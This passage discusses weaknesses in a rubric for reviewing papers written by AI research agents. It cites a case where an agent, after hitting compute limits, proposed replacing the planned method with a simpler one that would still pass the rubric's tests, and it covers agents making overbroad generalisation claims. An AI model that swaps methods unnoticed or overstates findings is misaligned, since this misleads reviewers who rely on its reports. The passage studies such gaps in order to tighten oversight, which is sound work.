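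The rubric also has no test for whether the code implements the method in the paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research with models from 2025. Three of the attempts failed. In one, training hit computing limits after only 1% of its steps, and the agent proposed replacing the planned method with a simpler one. The simpler program could have passed the tests for model code, reproducibility and invalid numbers. A reviewer would notice the change only by comparing the program with the original plan.

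Readers need to know more about a baseline than whether it was tuned equally. Ding and colleagues recommend that papers also name the source of the baseline's code and any changes the agent made to it.

Finally, the rubric does not limit how widely a paper can generalize. The agent in the example might write that its loss "improves image classification" after testing one network on two datasets. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a paper-writing system that at first allowed such sentences because each was linked to a claim the data supported. The researchers then made the system list broader categories that the study had not tested, such as "linear classifiers" when the experiment used only logistic regression. A program now rejects any sentence that uses one of these terms for a finding without also naming what the study tested. With the list, the system's auditor caught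 four of five overbroad sentences, up from three, but the researchers had designed the change after seeing those sentences.
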